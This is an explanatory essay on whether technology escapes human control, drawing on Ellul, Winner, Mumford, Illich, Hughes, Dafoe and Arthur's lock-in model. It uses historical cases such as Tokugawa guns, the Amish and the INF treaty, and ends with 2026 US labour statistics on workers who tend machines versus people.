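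The word "autonomous" comes from moral philosophy, where Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous if it follows laws it gives itself rather than laws from outside. Winner points out that applying the word to technology reverses the usual relationship between people and technology, because human will is the outside law that technology ought to follow. Ellul thought that people and technology could not both be autonomous, so people lost whatever independence technology gained.

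Neither writer believed that machines had minds. Winner compared the situation to a car whose driver controls the journey less than drivers usually suppose. A theory of this kind has to explain how technology can have a direction without having wishes, and Ellul, Winner, Lewis Mumford and Ivan Illich each explained it differently.

### The one best way

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) used "technique" to mean any rationally developed method for getting a result as efficiently as possible. Techniques in this sense include lathes, filing systems, propaganda campaigns and ways of teaching children to read.

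Ellul argued that once people can measure how well rival methods work, they no longer really choose between them. He thought people no more choose the more efficient method than they choose whether 4 is greater than 3. In his view, the person who appears to decide is only "a device for recording effects and results", and a machine could do the same job.

In Ellul's account, efficient methods then spread into fields where people had relied on habit, tradition or talent. People who keep to the older ways lose to rivals who adopt the new technique, and those rivals can win only by working as it requires. Ellul took many of his examples from politics and war, and thought that only propaganda could counter propaganda. Samuel Butler had said much the same about people who neglect machinery. Ellul extended the point to methods and added that the winners are no freer than the losers.

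Techniques also create problems that require more techniques. Ellul's example is the waste-disposal unit in a kitchen sink. It saves housework, but it washes food scraps into the rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break the scraps down, so people have to find a way to add oxygen to the water. The town then cannot stop treating the river unless its households also give up their disposal units. Big cities grow in the same way, because the transport and traffic control that make a city bearable also let it get bigger.

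New techniques also combine with old ones. Ellul pointed out that the internal-combustion engine made both the car and the submarine possible, and that civilians soon took up methods of calculation that armed forces had devised for military decisions. He concluded that technical progress tends to multiply rather than add up. Four techniques can form six pairs, and eight can form 28. Most pairs are useless, however, and somebody has to find the useful ones and pay to develop them, so people will develop fewer pairs than are possible.

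Ellul's comparison with 3 and 4 works only if everyone agrees on what to measure. Suppose one factory averages 800 parts a week, making 1,000 in good weeks and 600 in equally common bad ones, while another makes 780 every week. A manager who wants the highest output will prefer the first, but one who has promised customers 750 parts a week will prefer the second. Ellul mentioned firms that gave up high output for steadier output, and called this just another improvement in method. But those firms could not have determined by measurement whether steadiness mattered more than volume, and their workers and owners might have disagreed about it.

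He also reported that companies bought the patents on new machines to keep them out of use, and that in 1933 working machines from England's largest glass factory were bought and destroyed. Ellul expected technique to destroy capitalism because capitalism held it back in this way. Capitalism has survived, while the Soviet Union, whose admirers claimed that it adopted every technical advance, broke up in 1991. Owners can evidently refuse an efficient machine for a long time if it suits them. This is evidence against Ellul's claim that nobody chooses, but it doesn't show that people who don't own factories have a choice.

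### A machine made of people

The American critic Lewis Mumford thought that people had become subordinate to technological systems thousands of years before the steam engine. In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he argued that the first complex machine was made of people. The kings of ancient Egypt organised labourers into gangs with fixed tasks, while officials passed down orders and scribes recorded the results. This organisation built the pyramids with simple tools. Mumford called it a "megamachine" and thought that modern states and corporations had rebuilt it, with equipment replacing many of the human parts.

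The Egyptian version relied on force and awe of a divine king. Mumford argued that the modern version relies more on a bribe. It offers ordinary people food, comfort, medicine and entertainment on a scale that only rulers once enjoyed, as long as they take what the system supplies and don't ask for anything else.

Whether a benefit is a bribe in Mumford's sense depends on whether people must give up control over something else to get it, and whether they could get it any other way. A family that buys a refrigerator pays for it but gives up no rights. Henry Ford's five-dollar day fits Mumford's description better, because it came with home inspections.

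In the second volume, *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford discussed Butler's 1863 letter and took all of it seriously except the closing call to destroy every machine. The letter suits Mumford's argument because the people in it are comfortable and accept their bondage.

Ellul had already criticized Mumford's earlier work. Mumford admired the engineering of the printing press but deplored the vulgar newspapers it produced. Ellul replied that the newspapers were also a technique, because their contents helped readers put up with lives shaped by machines. Both men were explaining why people consent. But Mumford's megamachine has commanders who could in principle give different orders, whereas Ellul believed that nobody was in command. If only agents can dominate, as Philip Pettit holds, then only Mumford's of the two accounts describes domination.

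Mumford hoped for something like a religious conversion, after which people would value human life above machinery and recover an older tradition of small-scale tools and crafts. Winner found this unconvincing, because the world that had supported those crafts was gone.

### Ends adjusted to means

Winner asked how people come to want what technological systems offer. He argued that large systems often produce "reverse adaptation", which he defined as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". This reverses the usual picture of tool use, in which a person starts with a purpose, picks a suitable tool and judges the result by that purpose.

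He used American college-entrance tests as an example. Computers marked them, so they consisted of multiple-choice questions, which could not measure how well a student wrote. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers' warnings that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't require it. Tests meant to measure education had begun to change it, because schools were teaching what the tests could measure.

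Reverse adaptation also happens to organisations. By the 1970s NASA had landed people on the moon and needed something else to do. It proposed a space shuttle, flights to the planets and colonies on asteroids. Winner thought the underlying argument was always that nobody should break up such an accomplished team. He described similar reasoning about military aircraft, in which cities need the aircraft companies and the companies need contracts, so the nation needs the aircraft.

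Engineers who want to keep their jobs, and politicians who want the votes of the towns where engineers live, have reasons to find new purposes for existing equipment. Such a purpose can still be a good one. If a hospital buys a scanner to find one disease and learns that it can find another, the patients gain. But if the hospital orders unneeded scans to pay off the loan, it is letting the scanner's cost determine how patients are treated. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether anybody would choose the new purpose if they didn't already own the equipment.

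### Illich's car

In Winner's examples, schools and space engineers changed their aims. The Austrian-born social critic Ivan Illich described how a technology can also change people's surroundings until they need it, whatever their aims. He called this a "radical monopoly" in *Energy and Equity* (1973), an essay first published in the French newspaper *Le Monde*.

Cars have a radical monopoly when people can no longer get where they need to go on foot. If Ford put every other car maker out of business, it would have only an ordinary monopoly, because people who disliked Ford could still walk. Motorways separate neighbours and put fields beyond the distance a farmer can walk. Doctors stop visiting the sick because patients can ride to a hospital. When heavy trucks reach a village high in the Andes, part of its local market disappears.

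Illich used shoes as a simpler example. Many people in Latin America got about barefoot or in sandals made by local craftsmen. Then schools, employers and public offices in some countries began turning away anyone without shoes. People there now needed shoes to study, work or deal with officials, even though they could still get about without them.

A radical monopoly makes a technology harder to give up by removing the alternatives. A family that sells its car doesn't get back the corner shop that closed when its neighbours started driving to the supermarket. The family may reasonably say it could not manage without a car, even though its grandparents may have managed perfectly well without one in the same street.

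Illich also estimated that the model American man spends more than 1,600 hours a year on his car, including time spent driving, sitting in traffic, looking for parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, tolls, insurance, taxes and fines. He travels 7,500 miles in return, which works out to about 4.7 miles an hour, a fast walking pace. According to Illich, people in countries without a transport industry do as well on foot, and spend 3% to 8% of their society's time on travel instead of 28%.

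Illich gave no source for the 1,600 hours and did not divide them between driving and earning. The total is probably much too high for an ordinary driver who covers 7,500 miles a year. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that distance takes 300 hours. Nearly all of the remaining 1,300 hours would have to be paid work. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the car would then take about 65% of the driver's wages, and few families could have lived on the rest.

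In a more cautious version, the car costs $2,000 a year and its owner drives for 300 hours. The number of hours the owner must work to pay for it depends on the wage.

| Hourly wage after tax | Hours worked to pay for the car | Total hours, including driving | Miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 800 | 1,100 | 6.8 |
| $5 | 400 | 700 | 10.7 |
| $10 | 200 | 500 | 15 |

For an owner on the middle wage, the car takes a fifth of a year's pay and its effective speed is about that of a bicycle. This result fits Illich's view that free people should travel at the speed of a bicycle and that harm begins when vehicles go faster than 15 miles an hour. The table also supports his claim that speed increases inequality, because the same car's effective speed is more than twice as high for the best-paid owner as for the worst-paid.

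The result depends on counting all the work that pays for the car as travelling time. This is fair if the owner would otherwise work less. But someone whose employer offers only a full working week cannot work fewer hours by giving up the car, and would spend the money on something else. The car may also pay for itself. If it lets its owner take a job at $5 an hour instead of $4, the extra pay over 2,000 hours is $2,000, which covers the cost of the car. Only the driving time then counts, and the speed returns to 25 miles an hour.

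Illich could answer that the better job is out of walking distance only because everyone drives. That would be true in some towns but not others. Some employers moved to the edge of the city because their workers had cars, but mines have to be near the ore, however their workers travel.

Even a car owner who accepted Illich's figures would have good reason to keep driving. Once the car is paid for, leaving it at home for a day saves little more than the petrol. A five-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 25 miles an hour and an hour and 40 minutes on foot at three. Each journey by car makes sense, even if owning one looks like a poor choice over a year. The calculation is therefore more useful to people deciding how to build a town than to a driver deciding how to get to work. Illich proposed a collective remedy, a speed limit that people would set through politics. He offered much less support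 for setting it at 15 miles an hour, and admitted that there was little research on how vehicles affect how people spend their time.

### Washing machines and the housewife's week

Researchers have tracked time spent on housework since the early twentieth century by asking people to keep diaries of their day. In 1974 the American sociologist Joann Vanek compared studies of women who had no paid job. She found that they did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, although by the 1960s most had electric appliances that their mothers had lacked.

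In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that appliances made many tasks lighter, but families also began to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. Some inventions mainly saved work for people other than the housewife. A stove that burned less wood spared the husband and sons who chopped it, but she still had to cook. Servants and laundresses left, and the housewife did their work with machines. Grocers stopped delivering, so she drove to the shop, much as Illich's patients had to travel to the hospital.

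Suppose a washing machine cuts the work of a load of laundry from three hours to one. If the family used to wear a shirt three times between washes and now wears it once, there are three times as many loads, and the housewife spends as long on laundry as before. The family has cleaner shirts and her hands are less sore, which may be what they all wanted. If she would rather have had the time, the pressure to wash more comes from her family, the neighbours or soap advertisements. A diary of the hours she spent on laundry would not show who decided how often to wash the shirts.

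Later figures cover all women, including those with paid jobs. Ramey (2009), in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States*, combined old diary studies with recent surveys. She estimated that women aged 18 to 64 spent about 6 fewer hours a week on home production in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men of the same ages spent 13 more hours a week on it in 2005 than in 1900. Home production here includes shopping, caring for relatives and managing the household as well as cooking and cleaning (NBER, *Hours Spent in Homemaking Have Changed Little This Century*, 2008).

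These findings are consistent with Vanek's, because the average for all women can fall while housewives work as long as ever. Suppose housewives do 52 hours of housework a week and women with jobs do 26. If a fifth of women have jobs, the average is 46.8 hours. If two fifths have jobs, it is 41.6, a fall of 5.2 hours, although neither group's hours have changed.

Two thirds of the fall in women's housework hours came after 1965, when most American homes already had running water, electricity and a refrigerator, so appliances alone are unlikely to explain it. Women's paid work probably accounts for part of the fall, and men took over some of the housework. If an average woman did 18 fewer hours a week and an average man 13 more, their combined housework fell by only about 5 hours a week in 105 years.

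The housewives of the 1960s fit the pattern Ellul described, in which new demands use up the time a technique saves. The decades after 1965 fit it less well, because people with much the same machines divided the work differently and many women did less of it. Jobs and husbands, more than washing machines, had made this harder for their mothers.

### Is "technology" a scapegoat?

Winner quoted several critics who thought the whole approach was a mistake. George Kateb, a political theorist, scoffed at the idea that machines could develop a will of their own. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, objected to talk of people in the grip of their weapons. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he thought believing otherwise would make it harder to change anything. According to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*, the Jesuit scholar Walter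 Ong complained at a conference that discussed an essay by Ellul that Ellul made technology "a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought Ellul's idea of technique was too broad.

Piel's complaint also applies to the word "technology". Winner found that a 1909 Webster's dictionary defined it as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. By 1961, Webster's had widened the definition to all the means a people uses to supply itself with material goods. Under a definition that wide, the claim that technology rules people comes close to saying only that some human activities affect others.

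Blaming technology in general can also protect guilty people. Albert Speer, who ran Hitler's arms production, argued after the war that modern technology had multiplied the Nazi regime's crimes and might destroy civilisation next time. Winner rejected this as an excuse but noted that the public had readily accepted it.

Most of the theorists' own examples involve people who could have acted differently. Officials turned away barefoot people, NASA managers looked for new missions, and voters and planners paid for the motorways. Attributing these results to technology's own direction hides the choices people made and who benefited from them.

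Winner agreed that such criticism made "a great deal of sense" and that his own approach was one-sided. He replied that a built system, like a law, settles how people will live for years afterwards, usually with far less debate than a law gets. He compared the modern public to delegates who slept through the convention that wrote the American constitution.

Suppose a town council builds a thousand houses beside a motorway, five miles from the nearest shop. Thirty years later the residents elect a council that wants them to be able to walk to the shops. The new council can lower the speed limit within weeks, but it cannot move the houses. It can pay for a shop on the estate, but the shop may fail because everyone already owns a car and drives to a cheaper shop. The new council still has choices, but fewer than the first council had. Melman could still say that the residents are captives of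 other people, but those people have retired, so the residents can no longer vote them out.

Winner disagreed with the chemist Glenn Seaborg, a former head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who had written that people could tear down or modify any technology at will because they had made it. Winner called this "almost pure fantasy". Large systems supply one another, so a failure in one can stop the rest, as when much of the north-eastern United States lost power in 1965. People who remember such a failure are reluctant to let anyone but an expert touch the system. The more they would lose if it stopped, the harder it is to change, even for those who dislike how it works.

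He also doubted that everyone in a modern society depends on everyone else. A household depends on the electricity company, but losing that household would barely affect the company. Customers, like the mill owner's weavers, have some power over the company only if they act together.

Winner suggested three rules for people who build new systems. Ordinary users should be able to understand the systems, later generations should be able to alter them, and builders should prefer designs that leave people less dependent. The last rule needs an exception for cases like the pacemaker, since a patient would be foolish to choose a worse device just to depend on it less.

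For existing systems, Winner proposed an experiment in which a group would agree to do without a car, a television or a telephone for a while and carefully note what they missed. He called this "epistemological Luddism", meaning that the purpose was to learn rather than to smash machines. Discomfort that fades after a week was mostly habit, but if somebody cannot get to work, the dependence is real and the group has found out what it would have to change first.

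The experiment can measure what one household loses, but that household still lives in a town built for cars, so the experiment can't show what would happen if the whole town gave up driving and the corner shops reopened. Winner also suggested that society could stop repairing some systems when they broke down. He ruled out anything that would endanger lives, which excludes many water mains and power lines. The people with the least money would be the last to find substitutes for the systems left unrepaired. A business that tried the experiment alone could lose customers to a competitor that kept all its systems running.

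## Does competition force people to adopt technology? Theories and cases since 1967

Samuel Butler and Jacques Ellul both thought that rivalry left people little choice about which machines to use. Technological determinism is the broader view that a society's technology determines how it is organised. Most scholars use the term to dismiss an argument they dislike, but the American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a limited version of the view.

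Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, started from Marx's remark that the hand-mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. He found two claims in it, that technologies arrive in a fixed order and that each one imposes a particular pattern of work on its users.

Heilbroner argued that technologies develop in a fixed order. He pointed out that several inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps ahead of what came before, and that scientists can roughly predict what will be possible in 25 years. He attributed the order to the limits of knowledge and skill. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam but struggled to make a piston fit its cylinder, and nobody could build an industry on steam engines before there was a metalworking trade to supply them. Heilbroner admitted that he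 knew of no empirical studies of the question.

Even if inventions arrive in a fixed order, people need not adopt them. Heilbroner cited S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different ways to fly and 20 or 30 ways to control birth, and took such clusters as a sign that invention is not random. The clusters also give people many methods to choose from.

Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill led to factory hours. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery as capitalist countries without capitalists, so he thought Marx should have said that the steam-mill produces the industrial manager rather than the capitalist. He also accepted that society shapes machines. For example, the French and then the English devised interchangeable parts, but the method took hold in America, where the government supported it, wages were high and there were no guild traditions. He called his position "soft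 determinism", a phrase from the philosopher William James.

Heilbroner also limited determinism to a period of history. Where the market decides which machines spread, technical change acts on people as a force that nobody directs. He expected this to continue until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. If he was right, people should be freer to refuse a technology where competition is weak or where an authority can bind all competitors.

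### Bicycles and power stations

The sociologists Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, gave social groups a much larger part in explaining which designs succeed. Sociologists of science had begun explaining true and false beliefs in the same way, without treating a belief's truth as the reason people held it. Pinch and Bijker wanted to study machines the same way. Under this approach, a historian could not explain a design's success by saying it worked best, because people at the time disagreed about what it was supposed to do.

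Their main example was the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, racing cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from it, and makers offered them different machines. The air-filled tyre began as a way to meet one of these needs. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, John Dunlop thought it the best cure for vibration, but few people liked it because it was ugly and awkward to engineer. Racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and changed their minds about the tyre only when it proved faster. Klein and Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that this approach holds that the winning design could always have been different.

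The tyre fits that claim only partly. Its speed would not have mattered much if nobody had cared about racing, so a social group did decide what counted as success. But once cyclists were racing, anyone who stayed on solid tyres would presumably have lost to those who switched. People can choose what they compete over but have much less freedom once they are competing.

The historian Thomas Hughes found that politics could hold back an efficient technology for decades. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) compared the electricity supply of Chicago and London in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single cheap system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast, another at work and a third to read in the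 evening. British engineers were as good as American ones, but since 1882 Parliament had regulated the supply so that it stayed within the boundaries of local authorities, which wanted to control it.

As a result, electricity in London was expensive and little used. London could keep refusing because its households could not buy their power from Chicago instead. The refusal lasted until Parliament changed its mind and, in 1926, set up a board to build a national grid.

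Hughes took a middle position between the determinists and their critics. He thought people could shape a technological system while it was young but found it harder to redirect as it grew. He called this "technological momentum" in his 1983 book on electric power, which *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) discusses. Systems gain momentum partly by absorbing things that used to lie outside them. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* gives the examples of companies that buy their suppliers and try to control the unions.

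Sometimes a system grows for purely technical reasons. Suppose a district of offices needs 100 kilowatts by day and 20 at night, while a district of homes needs 20 by day and 100 at night. Separate power stations would each need a capacity of 100 kilowatts, but one station serving both districts would need only 120. Sharing a station saves 80 kilowatts of capacity, but afterwards neither district can change its supply without consulting the other.

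In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes described the "burden" of living with machines that other people designed for other conditions. Americans kept driving large cars, designed when petrol was cheap, long after it had stopped being plentiful. He still rejected the idea that technology drags a helpless society behind it, citing British local government as evidence. A technological system can also lose momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting's *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* adds later phases to Hughes's account, in which people reorganise a mature system, fight over it or let it decline.

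### Dafoe's mechanism

Heilbroner had said that markets spread technology, but he had not explained in detail why a whole society could not opt out. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation he called "military-economic adaptationism". He wanted to show how technology could push societies in a particular direction even though people make every decision.

Societies differ in their tools and in how they organise people to use them. Some combinations produce more wealth or stronger armies, and societies that have them can conquer, absorb or outgrow their neighbours. Others see this happening and copy the stronger society before it reaches them. After many generations, the surviving societies resemble one another in whatever matters for war and production, whether or not their members would have chosen to live that way.

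Even a small advantage can create competitive pressure if it lasts. Suppose two neighbouring countries start out equal, and one adopts a technology that raises its annual growth from 1% to 2%. After ten years its economy is about 10% larger than its neighbour's, a gap that hardly seems dangerous. After 70 years it is twice as large and can pay for twice the army. The people who declined the technology may live comfortably all their lives, with the danger emerging only in their grandchildren's time.

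Dafoe expected this to hold only under certain conditions. Rivalry has to be intense enough that a society that falls behind loses its land, markets or independence. The technology has to give a large advantage that the society can't get some other way. The pattern should also be easier to see across many societies and long periods than in a single workshop or decade. This would help explain why historians who study one device closely, such as the bicycle, tend to find accident and choice, while people who compare civilisations tend to find trends.

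This is a more careful version of Butler's point about people who neglect machinery. It also distinguishes a society's power from the welfare of its members. Rivalry favours whatever helps a society survive against others, and that may leave them overworked or badly fed.

The argument that competition forces adoption can become circular. A historian can always infer an advantage from the fact that a technology spread, or weak rivalry from the fact that it didn't. People can test the theory only if they measure the advantage and the rivalry without looking at who won.

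### How chance can decide the winner

Competition does not always favour the better machine. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. This may happen because makers learn to build it more cheaply, or because users gain from having the same thing as everyone else. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which gain more from a track gauge if connecting railways also use it.

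Suppose buyers arrive in random order and choose one at a time between technologies A and B. At the start, half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each sale raises that technology's value to every later buyer, by 1 for A and by 2 for B.

| Buyer | Naturally prefers | Value of A | Value of B | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 8 | A |
| 2 | B | 9 | 10 | B |
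| 3 | A | 11 | 10 | A |
| 4 | A | 12 | 10 | A |
| 5 | A | 13 | 10 | A |
| 6 | A | 14 | 10 | A |
| 7 | B | 13 | 12 | A |

Buyer 7 would have preferred B but buys A because so many others already have. From then on everyone buys A. After 20 sales, A is worth 29 to the next buyer who naturally prefers it, but B would have been worth 48 to that buyer if all 20 had bought B. Although each buyer chose sensibly, everyone after the first few is worse off than they could have been.

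If the third buyer had preferred B, they would have bought it, since B would have been worth 12 to them and A only 9. The fourth buyer, who prefers A, would then have found A worth 11 and B worth 12, and the whole market would have gone to B. Early luck averages out in most random processes, such as a long run of coin tosses, but Arthur stressed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the argument, that it may not average out here.

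Arthur called this state lock-in and argued that ordinary taxes and subsidies might not undo it. In the example, a subsidy of 5 for B would have persuaded buyer 7 but not buyer 21, who values A at least 15 more than B.

Like the game between two mill owners, lock-in can leave everyone worse off. But people locked in to A need only agree on a date to switch together, and after that nobody wants to go back, whereas mill owners who agree to refrain can still gain by cheating. Sweden made a similar switch in September 1967, when its drivers moved from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning.

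The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that its makers had arranged the letters to stop the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned the layout because offices had the machines. Almost nobody switched to the rival keyboard that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although David cited wartime experiments by the US Navy which found that the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining a typist within ten days.

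Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found the Navy's tests poorly designed and noted that Dvorak, then a naval officer, appeared to have had a part in them. They preferred a 1956 study for the US government, in which ten typists needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. When those typists trained further alongside a group using QWERTY, the QWERTY group improved more. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that there was no good evidence that the market had missed a much better keyboard.

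They made the stronger case about typewriters, though IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur developed his model, still describes QWERTY as inefficient. Computer users can now switch layouts for free in their settings, but few do. Either the gain is small or relearning is too much trouble. The dispute doesn't refute Arthur's reasoning, but it makes it harder to say how often lock-in does serious harm, because that requires showing that the losing technology would have been better.

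### Early farming

Farming seems an obvious case of a technology that people adopted because it made them better off. The economist Samuel Bowles tested this in 2011 by estimating the calories people got per hour of work from wild foods and from the first farmers' cereals. He used archaeological evidence and records of foragers and of farmers who had hand tools and plenty of land. He included the work of storing and processing food, and adjusted for the long wait before a harvest and the greater risk of relying on a few crops.

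Bowles found no sign that the first farmers got more for their work than foragers did. His estimates are uncertain because they rely partly on data from people who lived thousands of years later, but they make it hard to claim that farming spread simply because it was an easier living. He suggested that farming may have spread because it supported larger populations and helped people fight.

Suppose foraging feeds 100 people on a stretch of land and farming feeds 1,000, though each farmer works longer for the same food. If the two groups fight over the next valley, the farmers can send ten times as many fighters. The foragers are better off individually but may still lose the valley. This example illustrates Dafoe's mechanism most clearly, and it also fits Butler's point about steam and population.

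Foragers and farmers competed for land, and foragers could refuse to farm as long as farmers did not want their land. Foraging lasted longest in places too cold or dry for crops, such as the Arctic and the Kalahari Desert. To keep foraging in a valley with good soil, people would have needed an agreement with every group of farmers who might arrive, including groups they had never met.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

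Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades the warring lords fielded thousands of gunmen. In his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword, though such a reversal is supposed to be impossible. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600, it brought gunmaking under government licence and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin thought the warrior class disliked guns because any farmer could use one to kill a trained swordsman.

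Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and gunnery schools continued to teach. In 2009, David Howell described a countryside where farmers commonly used guns to hunt and to drive boar and deer away from their crops. Japan kept its guns but largely stopped improving them, and hardly used them in war for more than two centuries.

The revised account of the case supports Dafoe better than Perrin's version would. The lords had been buying guns because their rivals did, and none gave them up alone in the middle of the war. Once one family had beaten all the others, it could limit guns for everyone and punish any lord who cheated. The sea protected the country from outside attack, and the government restricted foreign trade and travel.

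The restraint lasted as long as these conditions did. In 1853 American warships, with guns that the coastal forts could not match, steamed into the bay below the capital to demand that Japan open its ports. Japanese lords and the government began buying and copying Western weapons almost at once, and by the end of the 1860s an army equipped with them had overthrown the Tokugawa. The government had been able to prevent an arms race among its own subjects, but it could not stop foreign navies from arming.

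### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian group in North America with about 400,000 members, decide which technologies to accept by asking what each one would do to their community. Each church district, made up of perhaps 25 to 40 neighbouring families, sets its own rules. Many districts let members ride in a car but not own one, since owners would travel more and see less of their neighbours. Many keep the telephone out of the house but allow one in a shed at the end of the lane. A district may allow a workshop to run its saws on compressed air from a diesel engine but forbid power from the grid.

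The Amish know that a tractor ploughs faster than a horse, and that a farmer with a tractor needs less help from his neighbours. In many districts they have decided that the help matters more than the speed. Ellul thought people no longer made this kind of choice.

Amish farmers compete with other farmers and businesses. In the late 1960s, dairies began to insist that Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, cool their milk in bulk tanks, which normally ran on grid electricity. A farmer who refused would have lost his buyer. Church leaders accepted the tanks but had farmers cool them with diesel engines and stir the milk with battery-powered paddles. They also got the dairies to agree not to collect milk on Sundays. The farmers therefore kept their rules about grid electricity and the Sabbath, which would have been much harder for one farmer bargaining alone.

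Other conditions help. Members share the same restrictions, so the restrictions do not put them at a disadvantage to one another. They spend less than their neighbours on cars and equipment, and they help each other with barns and medical bills. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school after the eighth grade. The Amish also refuse military service, which they can do safely because their country has a large army. In Dafoe's terms, other people carry on the military competition for them.

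A person who joins the Amish church and then buys a car may be shunned by family and friends. Members therefore have more collective control over machines than most people do, but less freedom to decide for themselves. Most young people raised Amish choose to be baptised, which suggests that the rules suit them, though those who refuse face leaving the only community they know.

### A treaty to give up missiles

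The United States and the Soviet Union could not watch each other as easily as neighbouring farmers can, so they had to find another way to know what their rival was doing. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which both agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited to check the counts and watched the missiles being destroyed. After that, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five. Each side also kept inspectors permanently at the gate of one missile plant in the other's country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Soviet Union still built a permitted long-range missile at Votkinsk.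 One of its stages looked much like part of a banned missile, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner to tell them apart.

Inspection reduces the incentive to cheat even when nobody can impose a fine, because it helps the rival notice sooner. In the two-firm game, a firm that cheats gains one unit for each round before its rival notices and loses one for each round after the rival responds in kind. Cheating may look attractive if discovery takes ten rounds, but if it takes one, the firm gains only a single unit before the arms race resumes.

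The treaty was also unusually easy to comply with. It had only two main parties, and satellites can often spot missiles and their launchers because they are large. It let both countries keep similar missiles on ships and aircraft, as well as longer-range missiles that could reach the same targets. Since neither country had to give up an advantage it could not replace, the treaty is weaker evidence that rivals can renounce a weapon they consider indispensable.

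The right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed the treaty, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles unless the Americans did first. In August 2025 it announced that it no longer felt bound by that promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

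## Who tends automated systems, and what happens when they fail, 1983 to 2026

Samuel Butler blamed both competition and maintenance for making people the servants of their machines, and he wondered whether more people tended machines than tended other people. For the United States, the answer from official statistics depends on which jobs count as tending a machine.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status* gives averages for July to September 2026, when about 163 million people had jobs, including the self-employed. About 32.3 million of them tended other people, counting those who worked in health, care, teaching, social work and personal services such as childcare. That is more than six times the 4.9 million who installed, maintained or repaired equipment.

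Butler's stoker, however, fed the engine rather than repairing it, so a count in Butler's spirit should include people who run machines as well as those who design and program them.

| Jobs counted as tending machines | Millions | Jobs counted as tending people | Millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 4.9 | Health, care, teaching, social work, personal services | 32.3 |
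| The same, plus production, computing and engineering | 23.4 | The same | 32.3 |
| The same, plus transport and moving goods | 35.6 | The same | 32.3 |
| The same | 35.6 | The same, plus food service and protective services such as policing | 43.6 |

More workers tend machines than tend people only if every driver and warehouse worker counts as a machine attendant and cooks, waiters and police officers don't count as tending people. The broad categories are also rough. Production workers include butchers, transport workers include people who carry boxes by hand, and health workers include radiographers, who operate scanners all day.

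Surveys also differ on the number of repair workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which is based on a survey of employers, found 6.1 million in May 2025. The household survey found 5.2 million that summer, even though it includes self-employed repairers, whom the employer survey leaves out. The difference may arise because employers and workers describe the same job differently.

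Over the next decade, employment should shift towards tending people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Employment Projections*, 2026) expects jobs in healthcare support to grow by 13.3% between 2025 and 2035 and computing jobs by 7.3%, while production jobs shrink by 0.4%. The projections assume that technology advances at about its historical pace. The agency warns that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster.

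The number of people who tend a machine is also a poor measure of how much everyone else depends on it. In May 2025, American employers had 13,030 workers setting up and tending knitting and weaving machines, but only 8,520 power distributors and dispatchers, who direct the flow of electricity. A strike by the dispatchers would affect far more people than a strike by the textile workers. The dispatchers' average pay was $111,320 a year, compared with $40,720 for the textile workers.

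### People who maintain software

Neither survey has a separate category for data labellers or content moderators, who also maintain software. Data labellers prepare the examples a program learns from, for instance by marking pedestrians in street photographs or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Content moderators decide whether to remove posts that users or automatic filters have flagged. The work never finishes, because people invent new slang and frauds, and a filter trained on last year's posts will miss some of them.

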